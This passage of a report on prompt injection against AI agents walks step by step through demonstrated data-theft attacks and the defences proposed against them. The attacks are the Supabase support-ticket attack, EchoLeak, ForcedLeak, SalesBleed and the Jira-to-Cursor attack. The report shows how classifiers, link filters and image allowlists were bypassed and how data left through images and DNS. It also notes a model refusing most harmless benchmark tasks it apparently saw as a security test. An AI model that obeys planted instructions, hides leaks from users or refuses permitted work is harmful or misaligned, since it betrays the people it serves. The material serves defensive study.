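The kind of work mattered more. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded within 15 attempts in 4.1 percent of cases when it operated a computer through the screen, 0.3 percent when it wrote code and 0.0 percent when it called tools. A customer service chatbot's work is most like calling tools, so the overall figure may overstate its risk.

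Two features of the test could make the models look safer than they are. According to Gray Swan's *Your AI agent can be compromised*, an attack counts only if the agent both does the harmful thing and hides it from the user, so a leak the user could have noticed does not count, even if the data got out. The test also uses a fixed set of attacks. Attackers who can adapt to a particular model generally do better than a fixed set suggests, and in one public contest they broke all 13 models they tried.

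A model's score can also change without any change to the model. When Anthropic released Opus 5, it reported an attack success rate of 2.0 percent within 15 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. By September the figure was 4.8 percent, probably because the test had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks. The same article reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. But Anthropic noted in September that browser attacks developed against an older model still worked on newer ones if the additional safeguards were off.

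None of these tests measures what happens when a customer asks for someone else's order or gives a false name. Another OpenAI test comes a little closer, placing Astra in simulated workplace applications with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, where a careful agent could always find a safe way to finish the task. Astra sent data where it should not have in 4.3 percent of cases, and in 4.5 percent with OpenAI's default policy, which tells the model when to ask the user for approval. OpenAI made the tasks deliberately difficult, so ordinary work should go wrong less often. Still, a model that almost never lets a user override the developer can leak data by misjudging who should have it.

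### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

The 95 percent chance of a breach within 300 attempts, mentioned earlier for a guard that fails 1 percent of the time, comes from a simple formula. Suppose each attempt has a probability *p* of success, and the result of one attempt has no effect on the others. An attempt then fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

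1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For that guard, 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05, which leaves 95 percent. Lower success rates give these results:

| Success rate per attempt | 15 attempts | 300 attempts | 3,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 0.15% | 3% | 26% |

If the success rate falls tenfold, an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. This could stop someone who types each message by hand, but a program could easily send 3,000 messages unless the company limits the number.

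The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but real ones seldom are. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from an earlier Gray Swan test, in which a single strong attack succeeded 4.7 percent of the time. If attempts were independent, the success rate would be 38 percent after ten attempts and 99 percent after 100. The measured rates were 33.6 and 63 percent.

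One likely reason is that an average combines easy targets with hard ones. If attacks succeed 10 percent of the time against one chatbot and never against another, the average rate is 5 percent, and the formula predicts a more than 99 percent chance of success within 100 attempts. But 100 attempts will almost certainly succeed against the first chatbot and always fail against the second, so the true average chance is about 50 percent. An attacker with only one target may therefore do worse than the formula predicts, while one who can choose among many companies can look for the weak ones.

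Attack attempts also affect one another, since attackers learn from refusals and companies can notice failures. David C of the National Cyber Security Centre advises developers to log failed tool calls, which may reveal an attack while the attacker is still refining it. Resending an identical message may achieve nothing if the model's settings make it respond almost the same way each time.

### Whether lower rates are enough

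David C's December 2025 article argues that models have no built-in boundary between instructions and data, so training a model to favour the developer's instructions, or marking which text is data, adds a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. The article suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

David C also fears a repeat of SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, after companies had built databases into many websites without protecting them. Safer defaults made the attack rare, but only after years of breaches. Companies are now adding models to applications in the same way, and there may be no complete fix to adopt later.

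The September 2026 results are consistent with this argument, because a rate of 0.1 percent is still above zero, but they weaken any suggestion that training is futile. If a stranger sends planted instructions to 1,000 assistants, a success rate of 3.77 percent means about 38 victims on average, and a rate of 0.21 percent means about two. The lower rate would prevent about 36 of 38 thefts, even if the flaw remains. The real number would vary widely, because an email that fools one copy of a model may fool most of them.

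Real attackers also face obstacles that the tests remove. Anthropic points out that they usually don't know exactly how the target system works, and that repeated attempts make them easier to detect. Companies can also add defences at different points. Anthropic's products check incoming text for planted instructions, and its programming tool also checks what the agent is about to do, so an attack on that tool has to get past both checks as well as the model.

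A public challenge gives some support to the optimistic view. Willison (2026) describes how Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email an assistant that ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and try to make it reveal a secret. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and all of them failed. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate was probably below 0.05 percent, because a rate that high would have produced at least one leak with 95 percent probability. However, the assistant was guarding a file of credentials, and its instructions told it never to reveal them in response to an email. Credentials are also the kind of data that models in the banking study protected best. The result is weaker evidence that an assistant would protect a customer's address, which it must sometimes give out.

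The protection offered by a low attack success rate depends on what one success exposes. If an assistant can read only one customer's records during a conversation, each successful attack harms one person, so halving the rate halves the harm. A company can manage those losses much as a bank manages card fraud. If the assistant's service account can read every customer's records, a single success may be enough to copy them all, and a rate of 0.1 percent is unlikely to deter an attacker who can make 3,000 attempts.

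## Hidden instructions in stored text that make an assistant leak records (2025 to 2026)

Restricting an assistant to the records its user may see works well when the user is the attacker, but less well against indirect prompt injection. In that attack, a stranger leaves instructions in a support ticket, an email or a web form, and an employee's assistant later reads them. The employee is allowed to see the data the assistant fetches, so checking the employee's permissions doesn't block the request.

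Suppose an employee of the online shop asks the staff assistant to summarise the week's complaints. One complaint tells the assistant to look up other customers' addresses and include them in its reply to the complainant. The shop has correctly authenticated the employee, and `get_order` confirms that the employee may open any order. Both checks apply only to the employee, so they can't detect that the request for addresses came from the complaint.

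Park, in *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part IV*, a study for the security company Trend Micro, calls this a stored prompt injection and demonstrates it on a test agent connected to a sample database. A customer service representative makes a routine request for a customer's purchase record, which they are authorised to see. The database returns the record along with text that an attacker had typed into a field such as the delivery instructions. The model is supposed to summarise the record, but it follows the attacker's text and emails the representative's colleagues a fake notice from the IT department with a link to a malicious site.

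Park describes an attacker who causes a phishing email to be sent from inside the company. Pedro and colleagues had earlier used a planted job advertisement to change a victim's email address in much the same way. To steal records, an attacker must also get the assistant to put them somewhere the attacker can read them.

### The Supabase demonstration

Supabase hosts PostgreSQL databases for app developers and publishes an MCP server, software that lets an AI agent work with those databases. In July 2025 the security company General Analysis showed how a customer of an app built on Supabase could use a support ticket to obtain the app's secrets.

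The demonstration involved an imaginary company that kept its support tickets in a Supabase database with row-level security turned on. Another table held integration tokens, which are credentials that let the company's software connect to other services. (They have nothing to do with the tokens of text that a model reads.) Pomerium's *When AI Has Root* sets out who could do what:

| Who | Database login | Support tickets | Integration tokens |
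|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | `anon`, subject to row-level security | Can open a ticket and add messages to it | No access |
| Support agent (a person) | `support`, with limited rights | Can read and answer tickets | No access |
| Developer's coding assistant | `service_role`, exempt from row-level security | Can read and change everything | Can read and change everything |

The attack had five steps.

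1. The attacker opens a ticket through the public support form. The message is addressed to the coding assistant and tells it to read the table of integration tokens and add the contents to the ticket.
2. A developer asks Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, to show the latest tickets.
3. The agent looks up the structure of the database and writes a query for the newest ticket. The MCP server runs the query as `service_role` and returns the ticket's messages, including the attacker's.
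4. The model treats the attacker's message as an instruction. It writes one query that reads every row of the token table and another that inserts those rows into the ticket as a new message.
5. The attacker reloads the ticket page and reads the tokens.

Neither the customer's login nor the support agent's could have opened the token table. The attack worked because the assistant read the customer's text while using the company's most powerful login. Pomerium, which sells software for controlling agents' access, points out that the assistant violated no database permissions and calls this a confused deputy problem.

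If the assistant had used the support agent's login, the database would have blocked it from reading the tokens. This would have been much safer, but the attacker could still have asked for other customers' tickets, because a support agent can read tickets and reply to them. Least privilege limits the data a planted instruction can reach, but an assistant that handles support tickets needs access to some private data to be useful.

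### Supabase's reply

A Supabase engineer soon responded on the discussion site Hacker News. A few weeks earlier, the company had started wrapping the results of each query in a warning to the model not to follow any commands inside. The published attacks then stopped working, even on less capable models such as Claude Haiku 3.5. The engineer added that prompt injection was still unsolved, and complained that General Analysis had neither followed Supabase's process for reporting flaws nor answered its messages.

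In its defence, Supabase wrote in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (September 2025) that nobody had reported a leak of its customers' data through MCP, so General Analysis's attack was a demonstration rather than a confirmed loss. It added that MCP had not broken row-level security, although the MCP server in this case was running with higher privileges.

The second point is correct but not very reassuring, because `service_role` is exempt from the policies by design.

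Supabase concedes that it was wrong about the warnings. Together with experiments in using a model to spot dangerous content, they had reduced the risk but not eliminated it. This fits what happened in July. A warning that works against one published message gives some protection against similar messages, but the next attacker can write a different one and test it on a private copy of the same software before filing a ticket.

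Willison and Supabase disagree about read-only mode, a setting that prevents the assistant from changing the database. In *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, Willison argued that it would remove the attacker's way of getting the data out, because the assistant leaked the tokens by writing them to the database. Two months later, Supabase wrote that prompt injection was its main concern even in read-only mode.

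Read-only mode would have stopped General Analysis's attack at the fourth step, after the model had read the tokens but before it could copy them into the ticket. But the tokens would still be in the model's input, and a coding assistant often has other tools that could leak them. *When a Jira Ticket Can Steal Your Secrets* (Willison, 2025) describes an attack on Cursor by the security company Zenity that needed no database write. Many companies connect Zendesk, which handles support emails, to Jira, which tracks their developers' tasks, so that a customer's email automatically becomes a task. Zenity's researchers sent an email that looked like a bug report. It contained instructions for Cursor to search the developer's files for a certain kind of string and then visit a web address that included it. The string was a credential, but the email described only what it looked like.

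Supabase now runs its own MCP server, and its documentation recommends read-only mode by default. In this mode the server runs the model's queries through a database login that can only read, so the database rejects any attempt to insert text into a ticket, even if hidden instructions lead the model to try. Developers can also switch off groups of tools they do not need.

As another safeguard, Cursor and most similar programs ask the user to approve each tool call. A developer who had asked for a list of tickets might be suspicious of a query for integration tokens. Supabase recommends keeping this setting on but warns that people get tired of approving requests, and that the dangerous part of a query might be off the edge of the screen.

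Supabase's main advice is never to connect an agent to a production database, the live one that holds real customer data. Developers can test an app just as well on invented or anonymised records, and invented tokens are useless to an attacker who steals them. The company admits that many of its users don't work this way. People who build apps alone by prompting an AI often have only one database. The advice also doesn't help a support team whose assistant has to read real tickets. For developers who control the whole system, including the model, Supabase suggests CaMeL, a design that keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do.

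### The lethal trifecta

A few weeks before the Supabase demonstration, Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, had given a name to the combination that makes such thefts possible. An assistant has the lethal trifecta if it has all three of these:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, which is any text or image that an attacker could control
- a way to communicate externally that an attacker could use to steal the data.

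In the Supabase case, the three parts of the trifecta were the token table, the ticket, and the ability to write in a thread that the customer could read. Willison notes that a single MCP server provided all three. More often, users combine the three themselves by connecting several servers. A tool that reads incoming email, one that searches customer records, and one that opens web pages may each seem harmless to the person who installs it.

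The idea is practical because a developer can check for the trifecta by going through the list of tools, without knowing how well the model resists injection. If one of the three is missing, an attacker cannot steal data this way, even from a model that obeys every instruction it reads. When all three are present, the company relies on the model to resist injection, and even the best models in the September 2026 tests occasionally obeyed a planted instruction.

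The first two are usually hard to give up, because a support assistant needs both to read customers' messages and to look up their orders to be useful. Software companies have therefore put much of their effort into the third, by controlling what data can leave the system.

Supabase credits Willison with the idea but lists different conditions: a model that can interpret instructions, tools it can call by itself, and access to private data. A read-only assistant still meets all of these conditions, but under Willison's original version it may no longer have a way to send data out. This could partly explain why they disagree about read-only mode. Willison's version is more useful to a developer because Supabase's applies to almost every agent that works with private data and gives little idea of what to remove.

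The trifecta applies only to data theft. An agent that lacks it may still be dangerous, because planted text can make the agent delete records or send phishing emails without any private data leaving the company. The trifecta also does not distinguish between an assistant that can read one customer's file and one that can read a million.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot (2025)

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails, documents and chat messages. An earlier attack on Copilot worked only if the user clicked a link. In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research team at Aim Security, told Microsoft about EchoLeak, an attack that required no click.

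The method works because a browser has to request an image from its web address before displaying it. The address can include extra text after the name of the site, and whoever runs the site can read that text in the server's log. If a model writes an image address that ends in a customer's phone number, the browser will send the number to the site as soon as it tries to display the answer, even if there is no image at that address.

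*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from public accounts but does not reproduce it. The attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions. Later, the employee asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot searches the employee's messages and files for relevant passages and retrieves the attacker's email among them. The instructions tell Copilot to put the most sensitive information it has gathered in the address of an image in its answer.

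Microsoft had anticipated this kind of attack, and the email had to get past three safeguards:

- A classifier screened incoming text for instructions aimed at Copilot. The attacker's email read like an ordinary business request to its human recipient, and the classifier let it through.
- A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers. It looked for links written in the usual format and missed a less common one that puts the address on a separate line.
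- A content security policy, a list of the sites from which a page may load images, stopped the browser from contacting the attacker's server directly. But the list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address on request. The browser contacted Teams, and Teams contacted the attacker.

The email also told Copilot not to mention it. At most, the employee would have noticed what looked like a broken image.

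The attacker could obtain whatever Copilot had gathered for its answer, and Copilot could search every email and file the employee could open. EchoLeak is usually called "zero-click", which is accurate because the employee did not have to click on anything or even open the email. But the term could mislead, because the employee did have to ask Copilot something that led it to retrieve the email.

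Microsoft completed a fix in May 2025, and Aim Labs published its findings on June 11, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft made the change on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips embedded images and the less common type of link from outside content. Microsoft also reportedly let companies exclude outside messages from some of Copilot's answers.

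EchoLeak was a demonstration. Microsoft said that no attacker had reached customers' data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*. Reddy and Gujral call it the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, meaning that it worked on a real product.

Their claim that people had largely considered such attacks theoretical until then is hard to accept. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks that researchers had already found in a dozen products. Zenity traces the image method to June 2023, when the security researcher Johann Rehberger used it to get data out of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. At the Black Hat security conference in 2024, Zenity's Michael Bargury showed that planted text could make Microsoft 365 Copilot give up sensitive data. EchoLeak was new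 in that it got past all of Microsoft's safeguards at once.

Reddy and Gujral compare eight defences against the attack and expect four to prevent the automatic transmission of data: a list of permitted addresses, stricter rules on loading images, a company-run server that releases only images with a valid signature, and human approval before Copilot uses outside content. The first three do not require anyone to recognise the malicious email. The researchers ran no experiments, so these are judgments.

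They also suggest Copilot should answer questions about internal projects only from internal sources, unless the user asks for outside material. An email from a stranger would then never enter the answer. But Copilot would also miss relevant outside information, which might be most of what matters to an employee who deals mainly with clients or suppliers.

### ForcedLeak in Salesforce Agentforce (2025)

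Salesforce sells software for keeping records of customers and sales. Its Agentforce platform lets companies build agents that work with these records. Many companies also use Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature, which puts a form on a public website where people, such as conference attendees, can leave their contact details. Each submission becomes a record of a "lead", or potential customer.

The Hacker News (2025), a security news site, describes a flaw that Noma Security reported to Salesforce on July 28, 2025. Noma named it ForcedLeak and rated its severity 9.4 out of 10. The attacker typed instructions into a lead form's description field, which holds tens of thousands of characters, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025). When an employee later asked the agent to deal with the lead, it answered the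 employee's question and also followed the attacker's instructions.

The planted text asked for the email addresses of the company's other leads and told the agent to include them in the address of an image. Like Microsoft, Salesforce had a list of sites from which the page could load images. One domain on the list had once been associated with Salesforce, but its registration had expired. The researchers bought it for about $5, The Hacker News reports, and the page then treated their server as trusted. The list worked as intended, but nobody had checked who owned the sites on it, a mistake Willison (2025) also highlights.

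Salesforce took back the domain and made Agentforce check links against a list of trusted addresses before producing or opening them. The company described this as a way to prevent data leaks after a successful injection, which is sensible because the model may not recognise every attack.

ForcedLeak was a demonstration by Noma, with no confirmed loss. The headline of SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* could give the impression that someone stole customer records, but the article says only that criminals could have used the method.

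### SalesBleed in Salesforce Agentforce (2026)

A year later, Zenity got data out of Agentforce through the same kind of form. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, reports that Zenity called the new attack SalesBleed and published it on September 24, 2026. The attacker again submitted a lead containing hidden instructions, this time asking for company names and deal sizes, and an agent followed them when it processed the record.

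The data left by a different route. Salesforce had begun removing untrusted addresses from an agent's output, but Zenity got around this with the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory. Before a computer can connect to a site, it has to look up the site's name in this directory, and the lookup normally ends at a server chosen by the domain's owner. An attacker who owns a domain can therefore collect data included in the name from the lookup alone, even if the computer never loads anything from the site.

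Zenity told Salesforce about the problem in June, and Salesforce finished fixing the bypass on August 18. SalesBleed was also a demonstration, and Poireault reports no thefts.

In both cases, Salesforce's repairs addressed how data left the system. Salesforce could not easily stop hidden instructions from getting in, because a Web-to-Lead form exists so that strangers can write to the company. It could filter what they write, but EchoLeak's email got past a filter designed to catch such instructions.

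A company that uses Agentforce can also limit what the agent can read. Zenity's researchers asked for company names and deal sizes, but noted that they could have requested anything the agent's search tool could reach, which in a typical installation includes the company's accounts and contacts. An agent that only sorts new leads may need to read just the lead it is working on. If it had access to no other records, it could leak only what the attacker had typed into the form. But a salesperson might want to know whether the lead's employer is already a customer, and an agent that can look that up can read records an attacker would want.

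### Exit routes for stolen data

In these attacks, the data left by several different routes, and a measure that closes one often leaves others open.

| Exit route | How the attacker gets the data | Example | What can close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared record | The agent writes the data where the attacker can read it | Supabase ticket | A login that cannot write there |
| Link | The user clicks a link that contains the data | The earlier Copilot attack | Removing untrusted links before display |
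| Image | The browser requests an image from an address that contains the data | EchoLeak, ForcedLeak | A list of permitted sites, none of which forwards requests or has changed hands |
| Directory lookup | A computer looks up a site name that contains the data | SalesBleed | Removing untrusted addresses before any software looks them up |
| Web request | The agent's own tool opens an address that contains the data | The attack on Cursor through Jira | A list of sites the tool may visit |
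| Message | The agent emails the data to the attacker | The bank assistant in Alizadeh and colleagues' tests | A fixed list of recipients, or approval by a person |

Software that blocks a route by which data can leave the system works the same way no matter how persuasive the planted text is. It also protects data the user is allowed to see from being leaked, which a check on the user's permissions cannot do.

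The weakness of this defence is that the company has to find every way data can leave. Microsoft's list of permitted sites was reasonable except for one service that forwarded requests, and Salesforce's except for one domain. After Salesforce fixed that, Zenity used the directory instead. A setting may also cover less than its name suggests. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes an attack on Rovo, an agent that works across a company's Jira tasks and internal documents. Hidden instructions made Rovo send both to an outside server, despite the organisation's controls on web search.

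Giving an agent few ways to send data out is easier than starting from a general-purpose agent and blocking them one at a time, because the developer will probably miss some. An internal assistant has almost no way to send data out if it displays only plain text, cannot open web pages and can write only to records that outsiders never see. Most employees would hardly miss images, but they would miss clickable links to the documents behind an answer. The application could still provide those links by creating them itself from a list of internal documents, instead of displaying addresses written by the model.

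### Whether criminals have used these methods

In all four main cases, researchers found a flaw and showed that it could be exploited, so the cases do not establish that criminals have stolen anything this way. However, Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals were developing tools to use against AI agents.

Reports of actual theft need careful reading. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, covers flaws that Capsule Security found in Salesforce's Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Attackers could exploit the flaws through public forms, and both companies have issued patches. The entry states that someone did exploit them and counts the result as harm. But an AI wrote the summary, and it attributes the discovery to a security company, whose own tests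 would also count as exploiting the flaws, so the entry is weak evidence that any company lost data. Fadilpašić's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (December 5, 2026) describes three similar methods known together as ReLeak. Its headline refers to a campaign that aims to steal data from victims, but that does not confirm a theft.

The lack of confirmed losses is reassuring only to the extent that someone would have noticed them. Microsoft runs Copilot on its own servers, so it was in a good position to look for signs of EchoLeak. Supabase had less information in 2025 because its customers or other companies ran the MCP server, and it said that nobody had reported a leak. The victims might not have known, since this kind of theft leaves the data in place and the employee who asked an ordinary question still gets a normal answer.

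The planted text may be easier to find than evidence of the theft because it usually stays in the ticket, email or form where the attacker put it. The Hacker News advises companies that use Agentforce to search their leads for submissions containing unusual instructions. This could reveal attempts made before Salesforce's fix, but a company would still need records of outgoing requests to learn whether any had worked.

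## Enforcing permissions outside the model (2025 to 2026)

Training, filters and lists of permitted sites make data theft less likely, but any of them can fail against a new attack. A developer can instead assume that an attacker will eventually fool the model, and limit the damage it can do. David C's article recommends planning for this worst case, and Microsoft's *Information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* adds that the model could cause the same damage by mistake, without an attacker.

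Designs based on this assumption range from a database login with limited permissions to systems that track every piece of data an agent handles. The simple designs take little work to implement and hardly affect what an assistant can do for a customer. More elaborate designs stop attacks that these miss, but they often prevent the agent from finishing legitimate work.

### The user's own login

A database can't apply different rules to different people if every request arrives from the same service account. One remedy is for the assistant to connect as the person it is working for.

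Microsoft's *Audit Frontier AI Agents with SQL MCP Server* (2026) compares three ways for an MCP server to log in to a database. The server can use a stored username and password, or an identity managed by the cloud platform, which leaves no password to steal. In both cases, the database identifies only the server. In the third method, on-behalf-of authentication, the user signs in and receives an access token, a signed digital pass. The agent forwards the token to the MCP server, which exchanges it for another that the database accepts. The database then treats the connection as the user's.

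Microsoft recommends this mainly because the database's logs will identify the person behind each query. It also makes row-level security useful again, since the database can now filter rows by that person's identity. Oracle describes a similar arrangement for its own databases, in which the agent can send any query but the database limits the results to what the signed-in user may see.

Microsoft's server is slightly slower with on-behalf-of logins because it rejects any configuration that combines them with stored responses, presumably to avoid giving one user an answer saved for another.

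Employees often have an identity that the database can recognise, but an online shop's customers usually don't. The shop's application can instead connect through a limited login and set a value that identifies the signed-in customer, which the row-level policy checks against each row. The model must not be able to change this value. In PostgreSQL, any login can alter a custom session setting, so if the value is stored in one, a model that writes its own SQL could switch to another customer before running its query.

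Access tokens also expire, often within about an hour. A thief who copies one has little time to use it, while a stolen password works until someone changes it. Short-lived tokens don't stop an attacker who manipulates the model during a session, because the model is then using a valid token.

### Narrow roles and fixed tools

A login can identify the right person and still have more rights than the task needs. Database administrators can grant rights by table, by column and by operation. In PostgreSQL, a role for the shop's parcel assistant might look like this:

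```sql
CREATE ROLE parcel_bot LOGIN;

GRANT SELECT (order_id, customer_id, status, delivery_address)
    ON orders TO parcel_bot;

GRANT UPDATE (delivery_address) ON orders TO parcel_bot;
```

This login can read four columns of the orders table and change one of them. It can't open a table of payment cards or set a price to zero, as Tenable's travel agent did. But it can still read every customer's order and change every delivery address, so it also needs a row-level policy.

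The developer can also write the query in advance and let the model fill in only part of it. Genkit's *MCP Toolbox for Databases*, a page of documentation from a framework for building AI applications, describes "authenticated parameters", which the software fills in from the user's login token. The shop's lookup could use this query:

```sql
SELECT status FROM orders
WHERE order_id = $1 AND customer_id = $2;
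```

The model supplies the order number for `$1`, and the toolbox takes the customer's ID for `$2` from the token. In the job board experiment, an attacker claimed to be user 2, and the model put that number in its query. Here the model might be misled by the same claim, but it can't set the customer ID in the query.

### How many records a compromised model can expose

Suppose the shop has 10,000 customers with one record each, and an attacker fully controls what the model writes, including its tool calls and queries. The number of records the model can expose then depends on the login.

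| Login the assistant uses | How the attacker reaches the model | Records exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator | Chat or planted text | 10,000 |
| One customer, with row-level security | Chat | 1 |
| Staff member responsible for 200 accounts, with row-level security | Planted text in a support ticket | 200 |

Administrators typically bypass row-level security, so a single successful attack through an administrator's login exposes every record. Under a customer's login, the same query returns one row, and if the attacker is that customer, nobody else's data is exposed. Under the login of a staff member entitled to open 200 records, the query returns all 200, because the database can't detect that a stranger's ticket prompted the request.

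If *p* is the chance that an attack succeeds and *N* is the number of records the login can read, the expected loss from one attack is at most *p* × *N*. With a success rate of 0.1 percent, the maximum is 10 records for the administrator's login, 0.2 for the staff member's and 0.001 for the customer's. Least privilege limits the loss by reducing *N*, but it does not change *p*.

Running the assistant under the staff member's login instead of the administrator's reduces the expected loss by a factor of 50. A developer would have to lower the attack success rate from 0.1 to 0.002 percent to achieve the same reduction through training. Repeated attempts raise the chance of a breach, but they can't expose more data than the login has access to.

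The calculation is less reliable if an attack can spread. In a shop where 50 staff members are each responsible for a different 200 accounts, 50 assistants may read planted text. An attacker who sends a ticket to each one could still obtain all 10,000 records, even though every login is correctly restricted.

### Progent: rules for each task

A staff member may need all 200 accounts over a month but only one to answer a particular ticket. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes software that sits between an agent and its tools and limits access by task. It checks each call against the current task's rules, which name tools and restrict their arguments, and blocks any call that no rule allows.

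Nobody could write these rules by hand for every request, so a language model writes them. In the researchers' example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a certain email.

1. The model writes rules that allow only a search for that email.
2. The email turns out to ask for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model proposes new rules that allow the agent to read emails and post to Slack. These would give the agent more power, so Progent asks for approval.
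3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name. The model proposes allowing messages only to that name. This would reduce the agent's power, so Progent applies it automatically.
4. One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. The agent tries to obey, but no rule allows it to send email, and Progent blocks the call.

The planted text might also fool the model that writes the rules, so Progent checks proposed changes with an SMT solver, a program that decides logical questions, rather than with a model. If the solver finds that the new rules would allow any call that the old ones did not, the change needs approval.

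With GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 1.0 percent. On ASB, another benchmark for attacks on agents, the rate fell from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. On both benchmarks, the agent completed about as many tasks as it did without Progent. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved harmful tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of useful ones.

These figures come from a deliberately lax set-up in which Progent automatically approved every request for more permissions. When a person reviewed the requests on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that planted text may loosen the rules through the update mechanism. The solver addresses this risk only if someone considers each request before approving it.

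The same paper points out that Progent checks tool calls but not the text the agent writes. Progent would therefore probably have missed EchoLeak, in which the data left through an image address in Copilot's answer. A company that uses Progent still needs to control what its application displays.

An attack success rate depends on both how often planted text manipulates the model and what the controls then allow. A weak control can look strong if the model resists nearly every attack. *Bounded Agents* (2026), which describes another way to restrict agents' delegated rights, therefore includes tests that assume the attacker has already compromised the model. In interactive use with Claude Sonnet 4.6, its restrictions lowered the task completion rate on AgentDojo by 8.6 percentage points.

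### CaMeL: planning before reading

Progent lets the agent read planted text but blocks tool calls that its rules do not allow. Google DeepMind's CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", keeps such text away from the model that plans the work. It builds on Willison's proposal to divide an agent between two models, explained in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026).

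The planning model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but no emails, tickets or database records. It writes a short program for the whole task. If an employee asks for a summary of the week's complaints to go to a manager, the program might be:

```python
complaints = get_complaints(week="current")
summary = reading_model("Summarise these complaints", complaints)
send_email(to="manager@shop.example", body=summary)
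```

Ordinary software runs the program line by line. The reading model processes the complaints but has no tools. Hidden instructions in a complaint can make the summary wrong, but they can't add a line that looks up other customers' addresses, because the program was complete before any model processed the complaint.

This protects the choice of actions, but planted text might still corrupt the data used in a legitimate action. Suppose the employee had asked the agent to email the summary to a supplier whose address appears in a complaint. An attacker could put their own address there, and the program would send the summary to the attacker. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which proposes an extension of the design, CaMeL therefore records where every value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy uses these records to allow or refuse the call. For example, a policy could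 block an email containing customer data if the recipient's address came from a complaint.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on five models in October 2026. They adapted AgentDojo so that one agent received the request and delegated parts of it to specialist agents, each protected by CaMeL. They turned off the policies on data, so the results measure only the effect of separating planning from reading.

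| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 84.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

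The task figures for Fable 5 exclude the 52 of 97 harmless tasks that the model refused, perhaps because it detected that the benchmark was a security test. Its small loss is uncertain because only 45 tasks remain.

CaMeL stopped almost every attack, but GPT-4.1 completed only about half as many tasks with it as without it. The planning model has to write code that handles a tool's output without seeing that output. The researchers had to add a full description of each tool's output format to get reasonable results.

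They suggest that the performance loss shrinks as models improve. The table supports this, but the results on their other benchmark, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, are less encouraging. CaMeL lowered GPT-5.5's score on those tasks by only 5.4 percentage points, but it lowered Fable 5's by 21.4 points, a larger drop than the much older GPT-4.1 had.

This approach does not suit some tasks, however capable the model is. *ATrust* (Zhang and Lu, 2026) tested CaMeL on AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks often require the agent to follow legitimate instructions that it finds along the way. Without attacks, GPT-4o completed 53 percent of the tasks on its own, but neither it nor the other four models completed any with CaMeL. On AgentDojo, CaMeL lowered GPT-4o's completion rate from 71 to 34 percent.

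Zhang and Lu were testing a rival to their own system, which could have affected how well they configured it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025), a response from the security company SentinelAI, reports a completion rate of 67 percent on AgentDojo, about twice what Zhang and Lu found. But a planner that must finish its program before reading anything is bound to struggle with instructions that arrive later.

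ATrust addresses this problem by using a small trained model to decide which parts of each tool's output the task requires. With GPT-4o on AgentDyn, the agent completed 61 percent of its tasks while under attack, and 4.4 percent of attacks succeeded. However, an attacker can try to fool the trained model. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, the attack success rate rose from 3.6 to 12.1 percent when the attacks were written to target the trained model.

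CaMeL can also fail when protected agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with a database of job applicants, where an attacker had planted an instruction to email the data to an outside address. A user asked the system to summarize the applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The first two agents treated the planted text as data. The coordinating agent then included the summary in its request to a notification agent, which treated the whole request as instructions from its user. That agent sent the Slack message and also emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

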